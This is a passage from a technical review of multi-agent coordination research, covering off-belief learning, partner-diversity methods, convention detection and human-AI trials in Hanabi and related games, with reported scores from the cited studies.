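In Hanabi, the conventions develop from the order in which level-1 agents give hints. To get its partner to play a card, a level-1 agent names either the colour or the rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave the partner with a card it can safely play. The belief model for level 2 learns this pattern, so a level-2 agent can often infer from a single hint that it should play a card. The next belief model learns from agents that already do this, and the conventions become stronger and more detailed.

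The agents come to rely more on colour hints as a result. Fukushima and Puphal counted how often agents played a card right after a colour hint had pointed to it. These plays made up 18.1% of the total at level 1 and 40.4% at level 5, while plays right after a rank hint fell from 36.9% to 24.3%.

In off-belief learning, agents therefore use conventions again from level 2 onwards, but every run can derive these conventions from the rules and the same random base policy. Designers have to agree on the base policy and the number of levels, but not on what any hint should mean.

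In two-player cross-play, the second level adds 2.4 points, the third adds 0.4 and the fourth adds less than 0.1. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores grows from 0.07 points at level 1 to 0.34 at level 4. This is still small compared with the gap of 2.37 points for other-play, but exact off-belief learning would have no gap.

### How small errors become private codes

The cat-or-dog game shows how such a gap can arise. In theory, Alice should remove the barrier at every level. A level-1 Alice hardly ever uses the light, and when she does, she uses it equally often for cats and dogs, so a level-2 Bob still has no reason to guess. In practice, Hu and colleagues found that their agents diverged between runs at higher levels. They explain that estimates for rare situations are noisy and that later levels amplify the noise.

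Suppose a level-1 Alice turned on the light in only four training games, three times for a dog and once for a cat. A level-2 Bob who learns from these games believes that a light means a dog with probability 75%. Guessing "dog" then seems to be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5, so he makes that guess. Any estimate above 52.5% would make guessing look better than opting out. A level-2 Alice can now earn 10 points by turning on the light for a dog, and she still removes the barrier for a cat. Her average across the two animals is 7.5 points.

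In another run, the four games might have included three cats and one dog, which would produce the reverse code. If Alice comes from one run and Bob from the other, they lose 10 points when she uses the light and earn 5 when she removes the barrier, for an average of −2.5. Hu and colleagues suggest fixing this with a higher temperature or more regularisation. A higher temperature would make Alice use the light more often, which would give the belief model more examples to learn from.

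Hanabi has a similar problem on a larger scale. The belief model for level 1 learns from random players, whose average score is close to zero, but has to generate hands for games between agents that score about 20. It is therefore often given positions unlike any in its training data. To study this problem, Cui, Hu and colleagues made it worse in *Off-Team Learning* (2022). Their version of Hanabi gave players two lives instead of three. In the hardest condition, they also removed the check that rejects impossible hands, such as one with a blue card where a hint has already identified a red one. The ordinary belief model then generated a possible hand on only about 83% of turns.

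Off-team belief learning addresses this by training the belief model partly on positions that the better players reach. It draws a hand from the belief model, advances that imagined game by one action of the base policy, and uses the result as a training example. The real game continues with the better players' action. The method doesn't train on the real hands from those games, because the model would then learn the better players' conventions. The model therefore keeps interpreting actions as the base policy's while it learns about unfamiliar positions. The hands drawn from the model were possible on more than 99.5% of turns. In the hardest condition, the method raised cross-play scores from 16.71 to 21.15 at level 1 and from 22.53 to 23.83 at level 3.

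The agents can also end up in unfamiliar positions when they play with strangers. In Hanabi with the usual three lives, ordinary off-belief learning reached its best cross-play score, 24.10, at level 3 and fell to 23.99 by level 5. Cui and colleagues then let agents also practise with partners from neighbouring levels, while still interpreting past actions through the fixed belief. Cross-play scores kept rising, to 24.24 at level 5, or 24.30 if the belief model also trained on these mixed games. Cui and colleagues describe both techniques as heuristics that don't converge to the exact solutions, and note that training the belief model this way may not help if the agents' play differs too much from the games it trained on.

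### Training all levels together

The k-level study by Cui and colleagues suggests that a simpler method can come close to these results. The other-play paper's k-level agents never scored above 6.87 in cross-play. Cui and colleagues reached 17.17 by training five levels one after another, for 24 hours each, and 22.14 by training all five at the same time, for 24 hours in total.

Training one level at a time lets each agent adapt too closely to a partner that never changes. A level-5 agent scored 22.77 with the level-4 agent it had trained with but only 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs, and lost all its lives in about 20% of those games. Training the levels simultaneously raised the two scores to 23.47 and 23.16 and reduced the share of lost games to 0.6%.

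When all levels train together, an agent practises with every version of its partner, from nearly random beginnings to the finished policy. This mix of versions behaves more randomly than the finished policy alone, so its actions reveal less about the hidden cards. Cui and colleagues confirmed this with a network that predicted hands from a level-1 agent's actions. The network's error was 1.70 for a mix of versions from different stages of training and 1.58 for the final version alone. The changing partner makes agents rely more on grounded information, as a large entropy bonus does.

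They also trained an agent to respond to all the levels at once, with most weight on the top two. It scored 23.29 in cross-play, about half a point below level 4 of off-belief learning. Unlike off-belief learning, the k-level method doesn't need a simulator that can restart a game with imagined cards. But it has no counterpart to the uniqueness theorem, and in the cat-or-dog game its level-1 agents opt out instead of removing the barrier.

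### Conventions that form during play

Off-belief learning also prevents agents from picking up a new convention from their partner. Suppose Alice and Bob play 50 rounds of the cat-or-dog game and learn the right answer after each one. If Alice turned on the light for every dog and no cat, a human Bob would soon understand her code. A level-1 Bob would still opt out in the last round, because he treats each of her signals as random, however well they matched the animals in earlier rounds. A higher-level Bob would interpret the light as if Alice were following the policy one level down, regardless of her record.

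This protects agents from private codes, but it also prevents them from adapting to each other and introducing conventions in the middle of a game, as people do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think that overcoming it will take fundamentally new methods. An agent that has trained with several kinds of partner at least has a reason to work out which kind it is playing with. Cui and colleagues suggest that adapting in this way during play may be why their agent that trained with all the levels did better than the level-5 agent.

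## Training with many different partners

Other-play, large entropy bonuses and off-belief learning either keep agents from forming private conventions or make every training run arrive at the same conventions. The main alternative is to train an agent with partners that use different conventions, so that it can't rely on any single one. Researchers usually build a pool of partners first, then train a best response to the pool, which is the policy that earns the highest average score with partners drawn from it.

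If half the robots in a pool swerve right and half swerve left, an agent that trains with them learns to slow down. Other-play teaches the same behavior, but it requires someone to specify that left and right are interchangeable. If the agent meets the same robot ten times in a row, it can do better by slowing down once, watching which way the other robot swerves, and matching it for the remaining nine.

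This works only if the pool contains both kinds of robot. If a designer trains five robots by self-play, and each is equally likely to learn to swerve to either side, all five will learn to swerve to the same side one time in 16. When that happens, the agent will learn to swerve that way too.

### Making the partners different

In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents to play Hanabi and reported that this did not produce high cross-play scores. Agents that learn together can all settle on the same private conventions, which makes the population in effect one larger self-play team.

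Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tried to prevent this by rewarding the partners for being different. They train n partner policies π₁ to πₙ and a common best response β at the same time, and maximise

Σᵢ [ J(β, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ, πᵢ) ] + J(β, β) + α D(π₁, …, πₙ)

The best response has to play well with every partner and with itself, and each partner has to play well with its own copies. D measures the partners' diversity and α is its weight. In its simplest form, D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

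D = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_τ P(τ | πᵢ) log( πᵢ(τ) / π̄(τ) )

Here τ is the record of a whole game, P(τ | πᵢ) is the probability that policy i produces it, πᵢ(τ) is the probability that policy i takes the actions in it, and π̄(τ) is the average of πᵢ(τ) over all the policies. D is zero if the policies are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, for two policies that never produce the same game.

Two policies can reach that maximum even if they differ in only one unimportant action. Lupu and colleagues therefore add a setting that makes D compare shorter stretches of play, down to single actions.

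The method was tested on a table with ten rows and ten columns. One player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell. Each row from 3 to 10 gives 1 with the column of the same number and 0.02 with the columns next to it. Column 1 gives 1 with either row 1 or row 2, so it works with two different partners, whereas no column gives 1 with both row 5 and row 8. The objective therefore favours column 1, which is also the safest choice with an unfamiliar partner.

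Lupu and colleagues trained 50 populations of two partners. The best responses to these populations all found the same solution and worked with each other. Without the diversity term, the best responses did only slightly better than chance with partners they had not trained with, and no better than agents trained alone.

In the longer paper of the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Hanabi with other-play agents as partners. Single other-play agents scored 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a pool of them scored almost the same, 23.66, and adding the diversity term raised this to 24.09. These scores are not comparable with other Hanabi results because, according to *Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022), the method took so much computation that it needed modified rules.

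Partners may also behave differently without following different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the example of cooks in Overcooked who take different routes through the kitchen but divide the work in the same way. Measures like D count these as different strategies. A large diversity bonus can also make the partners worse players. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025), which uses another diversity measure, partners in two-player Hanabi soon acted alike when the bonus had a weight of 0 and stayed varied when it had a weight of 1. A weight of 10 lowered their self-play scores without making them more varied.

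### Any-Play's diversity reward

Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, replaces the pool with one partner that can play in many styles. This partner is called the specializer, and the agent that learns to cooperate with it is the accommodator. A training game works as follows:

1. The program draws an intent z, a number from 1 to N, and shows it only to the specializer.
2. The two agents play. The specializer can let its choices depend on z.
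3. Throughout the game, a small network called the discriminator estimates the probability of each intent from what the accommodator has seen.
4. Both agents receive the game's ordinary reward plus a term that depends on the probability the discriminator gave to the true intent.

The total reward is

R = R_game + λ log q(z | o)

where q(z | o) is that probability, o is what the accommodator has observed, and λ is a weight. The added term is zero if the discriminator is certain and right, and negative otherwise. With 16 intents, a blind guess lowers the reward by 2.77λ, and a probability of 90% on the true intent lowers it by only 0.11λ. The specializer therefore gains by playing recognisably differently for each intent, while the ordinary reward discourages styles that score badly. The accommodator learns to recognise these styles and respond to them. After training, Lucas and Allen test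 only the accommodator.

The first test of the method used the cat-or-dog game, with ten training runs for each number of intents from one to six. With one intent there is nothing to guess, so the method was the same as ordinary self-play and produced private codes. With four intents, all pairs reached the safe score of 5, the same score as with off-belief learning.

The first player has four actions in this game. Lucas and Allen set λ so high that revealing the intent mattered more than scoring points, and with four intents, each action came to stand for one intent. No action was left to signal the animal, so the second player learned to guess only when it could see the animal. With two or three intents, the first player could also signal something about the animal, and private codes returned. With five or six intents, four actions could not identify every intent, and cross-play scores were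 again uneven.

So a designer would have to choose the right number of intents, and in a longer game there is no obvious way to calculate it. For Hanabi, Lucas and Allen chose 16 or 64, depending on the network, by trying different numbers, though several others also improved on plain self-play.

### Partners from other algorithms

Lucas and Allen argue that ordinary cross-play is too easy a test, because a real-world partner may come from any method. Hanabi competitions in 2018 and 2019 had already included a track with mixed partners. The winner of that track scored 13.2 points, compared with 20.6 for the winner of the track in which agents played with copies of themselves.

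Lucas and Allen collected 128 agents from nine methods and had every pair play 2,500 games of two-player Hanabi, almost 41 million games in all. The pool included two older self-play methods, IQL and VDN. The last column below covers only partners trained by IQL, VDN or plain SAD, none of which was designed for play with strangers:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play, same method | Cross-play, other methods | With IQL, VDN and SAD agents |
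|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

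Off-belief learning had the best score with partners trained by the same method and the worst with all others. Other-play helped plain SAD agents cooperate with partners trained by unfamiliar methods, but it did not help agents that already had the auxiliary task. Any-Play came first in both columns on the right, though the version with the auxiliary task lost 1.6 points in self-play. Even so, 7.4 points out of 25 is a poor result, and no method in the table produced agents that cooperate well with ordinary self-play agents.

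The pool also affects the ranking. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD. Each variant of SAD counts as a separate method, so a SAD agent met many partners with related training, whereas an off-belief agent met none. Lucas and Allen discuss this bias but think building on SAD may have hurt their own agents' performance, since plain SAD did worse than IQL and VDN with partners from other methods. They also tested only level 5 of off-belief learning, which uses far more conventions than level 1. A level-1 agent might have done better with these partners, or at least failed in different ways.

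Defenders of off-belief learning can also reply that the test differs from zero-shot coordination, which Treutlein and colleagues and the poster by Lupu and colleagues describe as starting from an agreement on the training method. When an off-belief agent is paired with a SAD agent, the partner's designer has not followed any such agreement. By this argument, the off-belief agent's low score is not a failure of the method, just as pulling the odd lever is not a mistake when the partner turns out to be a self-play agent.

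This is a good defence of the method's guarantees, which never covered such partners. But a robot maker that has no agreement with its competitors still needs an agent that works with theirs, and off-belief learning doesn't provide one. A method's score with partners trained the same way is also a poor predictor of its score with other partners. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24 across the nine methods.

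### Decoding a stranger's hints

An agent whose partner uses unfamiliar conventions has to infer what the partner's hints mean. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, trained a separate network to do this. Like the belief model in off-belief learning, it predicts a player's own hand, but it learns from games played by several policies with different conventions. Its predictions for games played by a policy it had never seen were nearly as accurate as those of a network trained on that policy's games.

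One experiment tested whether a belief network helps an agent play with unfamiliar partners, using 13 SAD agents that averaged 6.26 points in cross-play. A best response trained with six of them scored 10.29 with the other seven, and 12.36 when it also received the belief network's internal state as an input. With other-play agents as partners, the same input raised the score from 17.49 to 18.30, or to 18.11 if the belief network had learned only from SAD games.

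Muglich and colleagues also added a search before each move. The program sampled possible hands from the belief network, simulated 200 games for each legal move with partners from the training pool, and chose the move with the highest average score. Search raised the plain best response's score with unfamiliar SAD partners from 10.29 to 12.01, but barely helped the agent that already received the belief network's internal state.

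A score of 12 is low for an agent with such accurate beliefs, probably because the agent has to give hints as well as read them. Knowing its own cards doesn't tell it how its partner will interpret a hint or react to it.

### Finding conventions in the cross-play matrix

Two methods from 2026 sort the pool into conventions before they train the final agent. Both start from the cross-play matrix. In the invented matrix near the start of this report, runs A and C scored 16 together, while run B scored 5 with A and 3 with C. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, from February, divides such scores by the average of the two self-play scores:

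s(A, B) = 2 XP(A, B) / [ SP(A) + SP(B) ]

The similarity is 0.70 for A and C, 0.21 for A and B, and 0.13 for B and C, so a standard clustering algorithm would probably put A and C in one group and B in another. The method trains a specialist for each group and, during play, selects which one acts.

It makes this decision with networks that predict the partner's current goal, such as fetching an onion or delivering a dish. Each group has its own network, and a global network is trained on all the groups. As the game goes on, the program adds up the differences between each group network's predictions and the global network's, and hands control to the specialist for the group with the smallest total. It picks the first specialist at random because there is nothing yet to compare.

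A signalling game of 16 rounds illustrates the need for specialists. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and takes one of four actions. Bob sees the action and either guesses the number, scoring 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, or opts out and scores 0. He then learns the number. If Alice uses a different action for each number, there are 24 possible codes, and Bob can work out hers after seeing three different numbers. Off-belief learning rules out this kind of adaptation. A single best response adapted about as well as the specialists when the training pool was small. With a larger pool, it settled into a fixed compromise, and the specialists did better.

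In Overcooked, the researchers trained with ten partners and tested with ten others in seven kitchens. The method matched or beat a single best response in six kitchens when the agents could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Its average scaled reward stayed at around 0.7 to 0.8 when the researchers fixed the number of groups between two and five. In the hardest kitchen, enlarging the pool from 5 partners to 75 improved both methods, but the specialists gained more than the single best response.

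A specialist follows whatever convention its partner uses, even a poor one. *ConventionPlay*, from October, trains agents to find out whether the partner can switch to something better. It builds the final agent in three stages:

1. The program trains 30 or 40 self-play agents, depending on the game, and groups them into conventions by the rows of their cross-play matrix.
2. It trains a second set of agents, each with partners from at least two conventions but never from all of them. These agents can adapt, but only within limits.
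3. It trains the final agent with both sets.

ConventionPlay's final agent can't distinguish rigid partners from adaptable ones at first, so it learns to try a better convention for a while and to adopt the partner's convention if the partner doesn't follow. With partners committed to the worst convention, most rival agents conformed within one to three steps, while ConventionPlay agents took three to six.

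The researchers used three games. In the first, two players have to choose the same action out of eight in each of 20 rounds. In the second, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, they build an object in one of five ways. The table covers the versions in which every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of each game's maximum, which many partners cannot reach. The baseline is fictitious co-play, a widely used method that trains one agent with self-play partners saved at different stages of their training.

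| Game | Fixed partners: fictitious co-play | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: fictitious co-play | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 37.4 | 36.6 | 24.0 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 56.5 | 60.6 | 53.7 | 66.1 |
| Building an object | 38.9 | 44.7 | 14.5 | 53.7 |

With adaptable partners, the closest competing method to ConventionPlay reached 48.1 in the matching game. In the building game, agents trained with many of the competing methods got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a way of building the object. When all conventions were worth the same, ConventionPlay had little or no advantage in most tests.

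### Coverage and cost

These tests are easier than playing with a true stranger. *ConventionPlay* used games whose conventions were all known and built its test partners to cover them. In the Overcooked study, the test partners were trained by the same procedure as the pool, with different random rewards. Hanabi has far more possible codes, and neither method has been tested on anything comparable. *ConventionPlay* leaves open whether its approach extends to many overlapping conventions.

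Self-play can also miss conventions that are hard to find. *ConventionPlay* includes a matching game with four equally good conventions, one of which allows six different actions and two of which allow only one. Most self-play runs found the convention with six actions. Drawing partners equally from each convention, instead of uniformly from the pool, raised the score by about 40% when test partners were evenly distributed. But this can't help with a convention that no run found.

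In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) paired 30 self-play Hanabi agents in all 900 combinations and measured how often an agent's new partner would have acted as its training partner did. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. These results suggest that a varied pool helps if it makes a new partner more likely to resemble one the agent has trained with.

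Yu and colleagues also found a way to vary the partner with less computation. For the last fifth of training, they replaced 20% of the partner's actions with random ones. The score with partners from other methods rose from 11.32 to 13.19 for SAD and from 9.97 to 12.14 for VDN. *PopGen* (2026) keeps a pool of partners but writes them as program code, which takes very little computation to run during training.

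Methods that avoid private conventions don't need a pool of partners, but they do need an agreement between designers, and some also need a list of symmetries or a special simulator. If the designers agree, they can expect scores of about 24 in two-player Hanabi. Training with varied partners doesn't require an agreement, but the designer has to generate suitable partners, and the best scores with unfamiliar self-play agents in these Hanabi studies were about half as high.

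## Hanabi agents and human players

Researchers have tested most of these methods with partners that learned Hanabi from scratch. People have their own conventions, so an agent without private conventions may still misunderstand human players, and they may infer more from its hints than it uses them to convey.

In 2020, Hu and colleagues ran a trial with 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, without any information about how the agents worked. Some deals are much harder than others, so the researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

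| | With the other-play agent | With the self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all its lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which this team scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The agents tied on the other two decks. If they were equally good with people, other-play would win at least 15 of the 18 decks without a tie only about four times in a thousand.

Teams in this trial kept their points even if they lost all their lives. Under the published rules, only 55% of the other-play teams' games would have counted, so their average could have been at most 13.75. The self-play teams could have averaged at most 3.75. The trial also does not isolate the effect of shuffling the colours, because the self-play agent came from an earlier project with a somewhat different set-up.

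Agents trained with other-play still did much worse with people than with each other, where they averaged 22.07 points. Hu and colleagues note that a hand-written agent from 2017 had averaged about 15 points with human partners, so the learned agent played with people about as well as a rule-based one.

Scores may also not reflect what people care about in a partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared learned agents with rule-based ones. According to Fukushima and colleagues, people preferred the rule-based agents even though the scores were similar.

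### Imitations of human players

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often replace the people with a network that imitates them. They train the network to predict the next move in recorded human games, then have it play the moves it predicts are most likely. This method is called behavioural cloning, and the trained network is called a clone.

The off-belief learning paper tested agents with Clone Bot, a model of human play. Plain SAD agents averaged 0.83 points with it, and other-play agents averaged 8.55. Off-belief agents averaged from 13.56 at level 1 to 16.76 at level 4. Level 4 uses many more conventions than level 1, so the conventions that off-belief learning derives from random play apparently overlap with human ones. For example, both off-belief agents and humans tend to play a card as soon as a colour hint points to it.

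A clone is only a limited stand-in for a person, though. It has learned only from positions that people reached, so a few mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar positions, where it makes more mistakes. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) found that two clones, each playing two-player games with a copy of itself, lost all their lives in 11% and 18% of games. Their three-player clones did so in 76% and 66% of games.

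Nobody knows in advance how a clone will respond to a convention missing from its data. An agent that trains with the clone can learn to exploit responses that a real person might not share. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained an agent with a clone that averaged 19.72 points when playing with itself. The agent and the clone averaged 23.19 together, and the researchers suspect that the agent had partly adapted to the clone's flaws. They also note that people may quit if their partner's moves make no sense to them.

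Dizdarević and colleagues' benchmark, AH2AC2, uses sturdier imitations called human proxies. The researchers first trained clones on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live. They then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human moves. Training minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_PPO + λ D_KL(π_clone ‖ π)

where L_PPO is the usual loss of the learning algorithm, λ is a weight between 0 and 1, and

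D_KL(π_clone ‖ π) = Σ π_clone(a) log( π_clone(a) / π(a) )

The second term is zero if the proxy gives every action the same probability as the clone does. It becomes large if the proxy rarely makes a move that the clone makes often.

The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when playing with copies of themselves, three or four points more than the clones, and almost never lost all their lives. Their most probable move matched the human player's 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones. Self-play therefore made the proxies much more reliable but slightly less like human players. People have not yet played with the proxies, a test that Dizdarević and colleagues call the ultimate validation.

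To stop developers from fitting agents to the proxies, the researchers keep them on a server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games. These were the first two-player results for methods that use no human data:

| Method | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |

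Other-play's median is well above its mean, so evidently many games went well while others ended in total loss. The comparison was uneven because the off-belief agent was a finished release, while fictitious co-play had a single training run. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training in Hanabi, for 100 games. It averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when given a written description of the human players' conventions.

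### How much people read into a hint

The convention gap is the failure rate predicted from the literal content of hints minus the actual failure rate. Researchers have measured it for both people and agents.

In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so the card is playable if it is a red 2 or a blue 4. The player can see some of the other copies on the table, in the discard pile or in the partner's hand:

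| Possible card | Copies in the deck | Copies in view | Copies unseen | Playable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Red 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Red 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Blue 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no |
| Blue 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

Three of the eight unseen copies are playable, so the play fails with probability 5/8, or 62.5%. This count works because the player knows nothing about the other cards in the hand. If people made 100 such plays and 10 failed, the gap between the expected and observed failure rates would be 52.5 percentage points.

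Fukushima and Puphal applied the measure to 9,017 plays from 425 games on hanab.live and to games between off-belief agents:

| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Convention gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
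| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |

People made more plays that looked reckless, and most of those plays worked. But people averaged 18.52 points while Level 5 averaged 24.16, so a larger gap doesn't mean better play.

Much of the difference between people and level 5 comes from hints about one card that mean the partner should play another. Players call this a finesse. For instance, they might agree that a hint about a card that can't be played yet means the card needed first is the partner's newest. The data contain 193 cases where a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that no hint had touched. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Plays of any kind after a colour hint about another card made up 2.64% of human plays and 0.28% of level 5's.

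Fukushima and Puphal suggest, as one interpretation, that off-belief learning may be unable to develop a finesse, in which a player points to one card to get another played. If one level never does this, the next level has nothing to learn it from, so adding more levels would not help.

People also expect this kind of reasoning from a machine. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 earlier games in which 228 people had played with one of three hand-written agents:

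| Agent | How it chooses hints | Predicted human failures | Actual human failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | To give the person information | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | To get the person to take a particular action | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | Like Intentional, and it also looks for intentions in the person's hints | 38.5% | 14.4% |

Judged by the literal meaning of the hints, people took about the same risks with all three agents, but these risky plays succeeded much less often with Outer. Two people made more than half of the plays, though the pattern held without them. When people played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% of the plays failed, compared with a predicted 72.2%. In games between people, only 22.3% of such plays failed, compared with a predicted 68.5%. A person who plays with an agent as if it used the finesse can therefore do worse than one who takes its hints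 literally.

The hanab.live players learned these conventions from a system that their community publishes and teaches to newcomers, rather than working them out during play. Even pairs of near-strangers had a gap of 22.1 points. The players' conventions are as arbitrary as those of many agents, but they are public, so a stranger can learn them before the first game. The figure of 26.16 is for such players and would probably be lower for casual ones.

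Fukushima and Puphal also found that a clone can miss the finesse. They trained one on 1,700 human games and had it play with a level-5 agent. It matched people on the common colour-hint convention, but its gap after colour hints to another card was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The partner may partly explain this, since a level-5 agent rarely gives such hints and a person might have failed with it too. The clone lost every game with its own copies, so they couldn't test it that way. The AH2AC2 proxies learned from far more games and may have kept the convention, but Fukushima and Puphal did not test them.

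### Blocking an agent's conventions

If a convention accounts for much of an agent's gap, removing it should lower the agent's score. Fukushima and Puphal tested this on a level-5 agent. Whenever the agent's preferred action was a certain kind of play, such as playing the newest card right after a colour hint, the program blocked it and the agent took its next choice. They compared scores over the same 1,000 decks with and without the block. Blocking any common play disrupts a game, so they also blocked plays at random at the same rate.

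The kind of play that contributed most to the gap made up 12.6% of all plays. Blocking it lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking plays at random lowered it by 0.27, so losing the convention itself accounted for only about 0.12 points. Blocking the top eight kinds all at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than the 0.77-point total from blocking each one separately.

When the researchers forbade the agent to play a card immediately after a colour hint, it often played the card a turn later instead, and the team lost 2.03 points. When they forbade it ever to play a card identified only by colour hints, the loss rose to 5.77 points. A small loss from blocking one convention therefore doesn't show that an agent can manage without conventions, because it may substitute another.

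These numbers are for an agent that was not retrained, and retraining would probably reduce the losses. The experiment also can't measure how much the finesse is worth, because the agents use it too rarely for blocking it to make a difference.

### Steering self-play with human games

An agent that is going to join an existing group could learn the group's conventions from a sample of its play. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed this in *Learning Social Conventions in Markov Games* (2018). Their method keeps ordinary self-play but also rewards the agent for predicting the recorded moves. In simplified form, training maximises

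J(π₁, π₂) + λ Σ log π(a | τ)

where the sum runs over the recorded moves a and the situations τ in which players made them.

In the game with hints A and B, if the group uses A for playable cards, a few recorded hints could be enough to steer self-play toward that code. Without them, an accidental bias would decide which of the two codes self-play develops. Tucker, Zhou and Shah pursued the same aim in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020).

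Hanabi has many more choices to settle, and a small sample of human games doesn't settle most of them. Dizdarević and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games for their benchmark. A clone trained on these games averaged 2.12 points when paired with the human proxies. Training it further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human moves, raised the score to 12.76. An agent trained as the clone's partner scored 19.41, below the 21.04 of off-belief learning, which uses no human games. With a clone trained on the full collection instead of the released sample, the partner method scored 22.59, but the proxies had been trained on the same games.

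The 2022 study by Hu and colleagues used about 240,000 games from another website, Board Game Arena. Their method, piKL3, first improves a clone by search. The program samples possible hands, simulates the rest of the game to estimate the value Q(a) of each move, and chooses moves with probability

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a) exp( Q(a) / λ )

Suppose the clone makes one move 80% of the time and another 20%, and the second is worth one point more. The second move's share rises to only 23% when λ is 5, but to 65% when λ is 0.5. Hu and colleagues used a range of λ values to imitate players of different strength, then trained an agent to partner these imitations while staying close to human moves. During real games, the agent searches again to avoid serious blunders.

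In repeated games with experts, piKL3 averaged 22.23 points, while an agent trained as the partner of a plain behavioral clone of human players averaged 21.21. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.097).

In another trial, 56 people of varying skill each played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. Games in which the team lost all its lives scored zero, so the results are not comparable with the 2020 trial:

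| Self-described level | With a human expert | With the clone's partner | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (17 people) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone, including two newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

The groups are small, and the two agents are too close to rank. The human experts, who had all played Hanabi for more than 500 hours, did very well with other experts, but with beginners they did worse than either agent did. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts find each other's play easy to understand because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. Beginners may not know any of them.

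## Language-model agents, with strangers and with their own copies

A language model can play a game without practice by working out a strategy from a written description of the rules. Any convention it uses in its first game must come from something other than practice, such as its training text. Different models learn from similar text, so they could in principle choose the same signals without having played together.

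Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small two-player games with two kinds of agent. A text agent is a model that chooses one action per turn after receiving the rules, its role and a record of what its player has seen and done. A code agent receives the rules once and writes a Python program that covers both roles. The researchers told both kinds of agent that their partner would be independent and asked for choices that would work with such a partner. They also warned the code agents that incompatible conventions often cause failures.

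Text agents played with either a copy of the same model or a different model. The copies had the same weights but different roles, and neither could see the other's reasoning. Hayler and colleagues tested code agents in three pairings. The first paired the two halves of one program, which resembles self-play because the model wrote both halves at once. The second paired programs that one model had written separately, and the third paired programs by different models.

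The table shows how often two copies of the same model failed as text agents. A failure is a score at or below a limit, which is 0 points in the cat-or-dog game.

| Game | Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | Signal the animal, show it or opt out | 53% | 9% |
| Repeated signalling | Play ten rounds of a similar game with other labels | 4% | 16% |
| Repeated signalling, scrambled | The same, but the sender can't see which signal a button produces | 8% | 14% |
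| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards, with a single best code | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical | Signal one of two cards, with two equally good codes | 21% | 20% |
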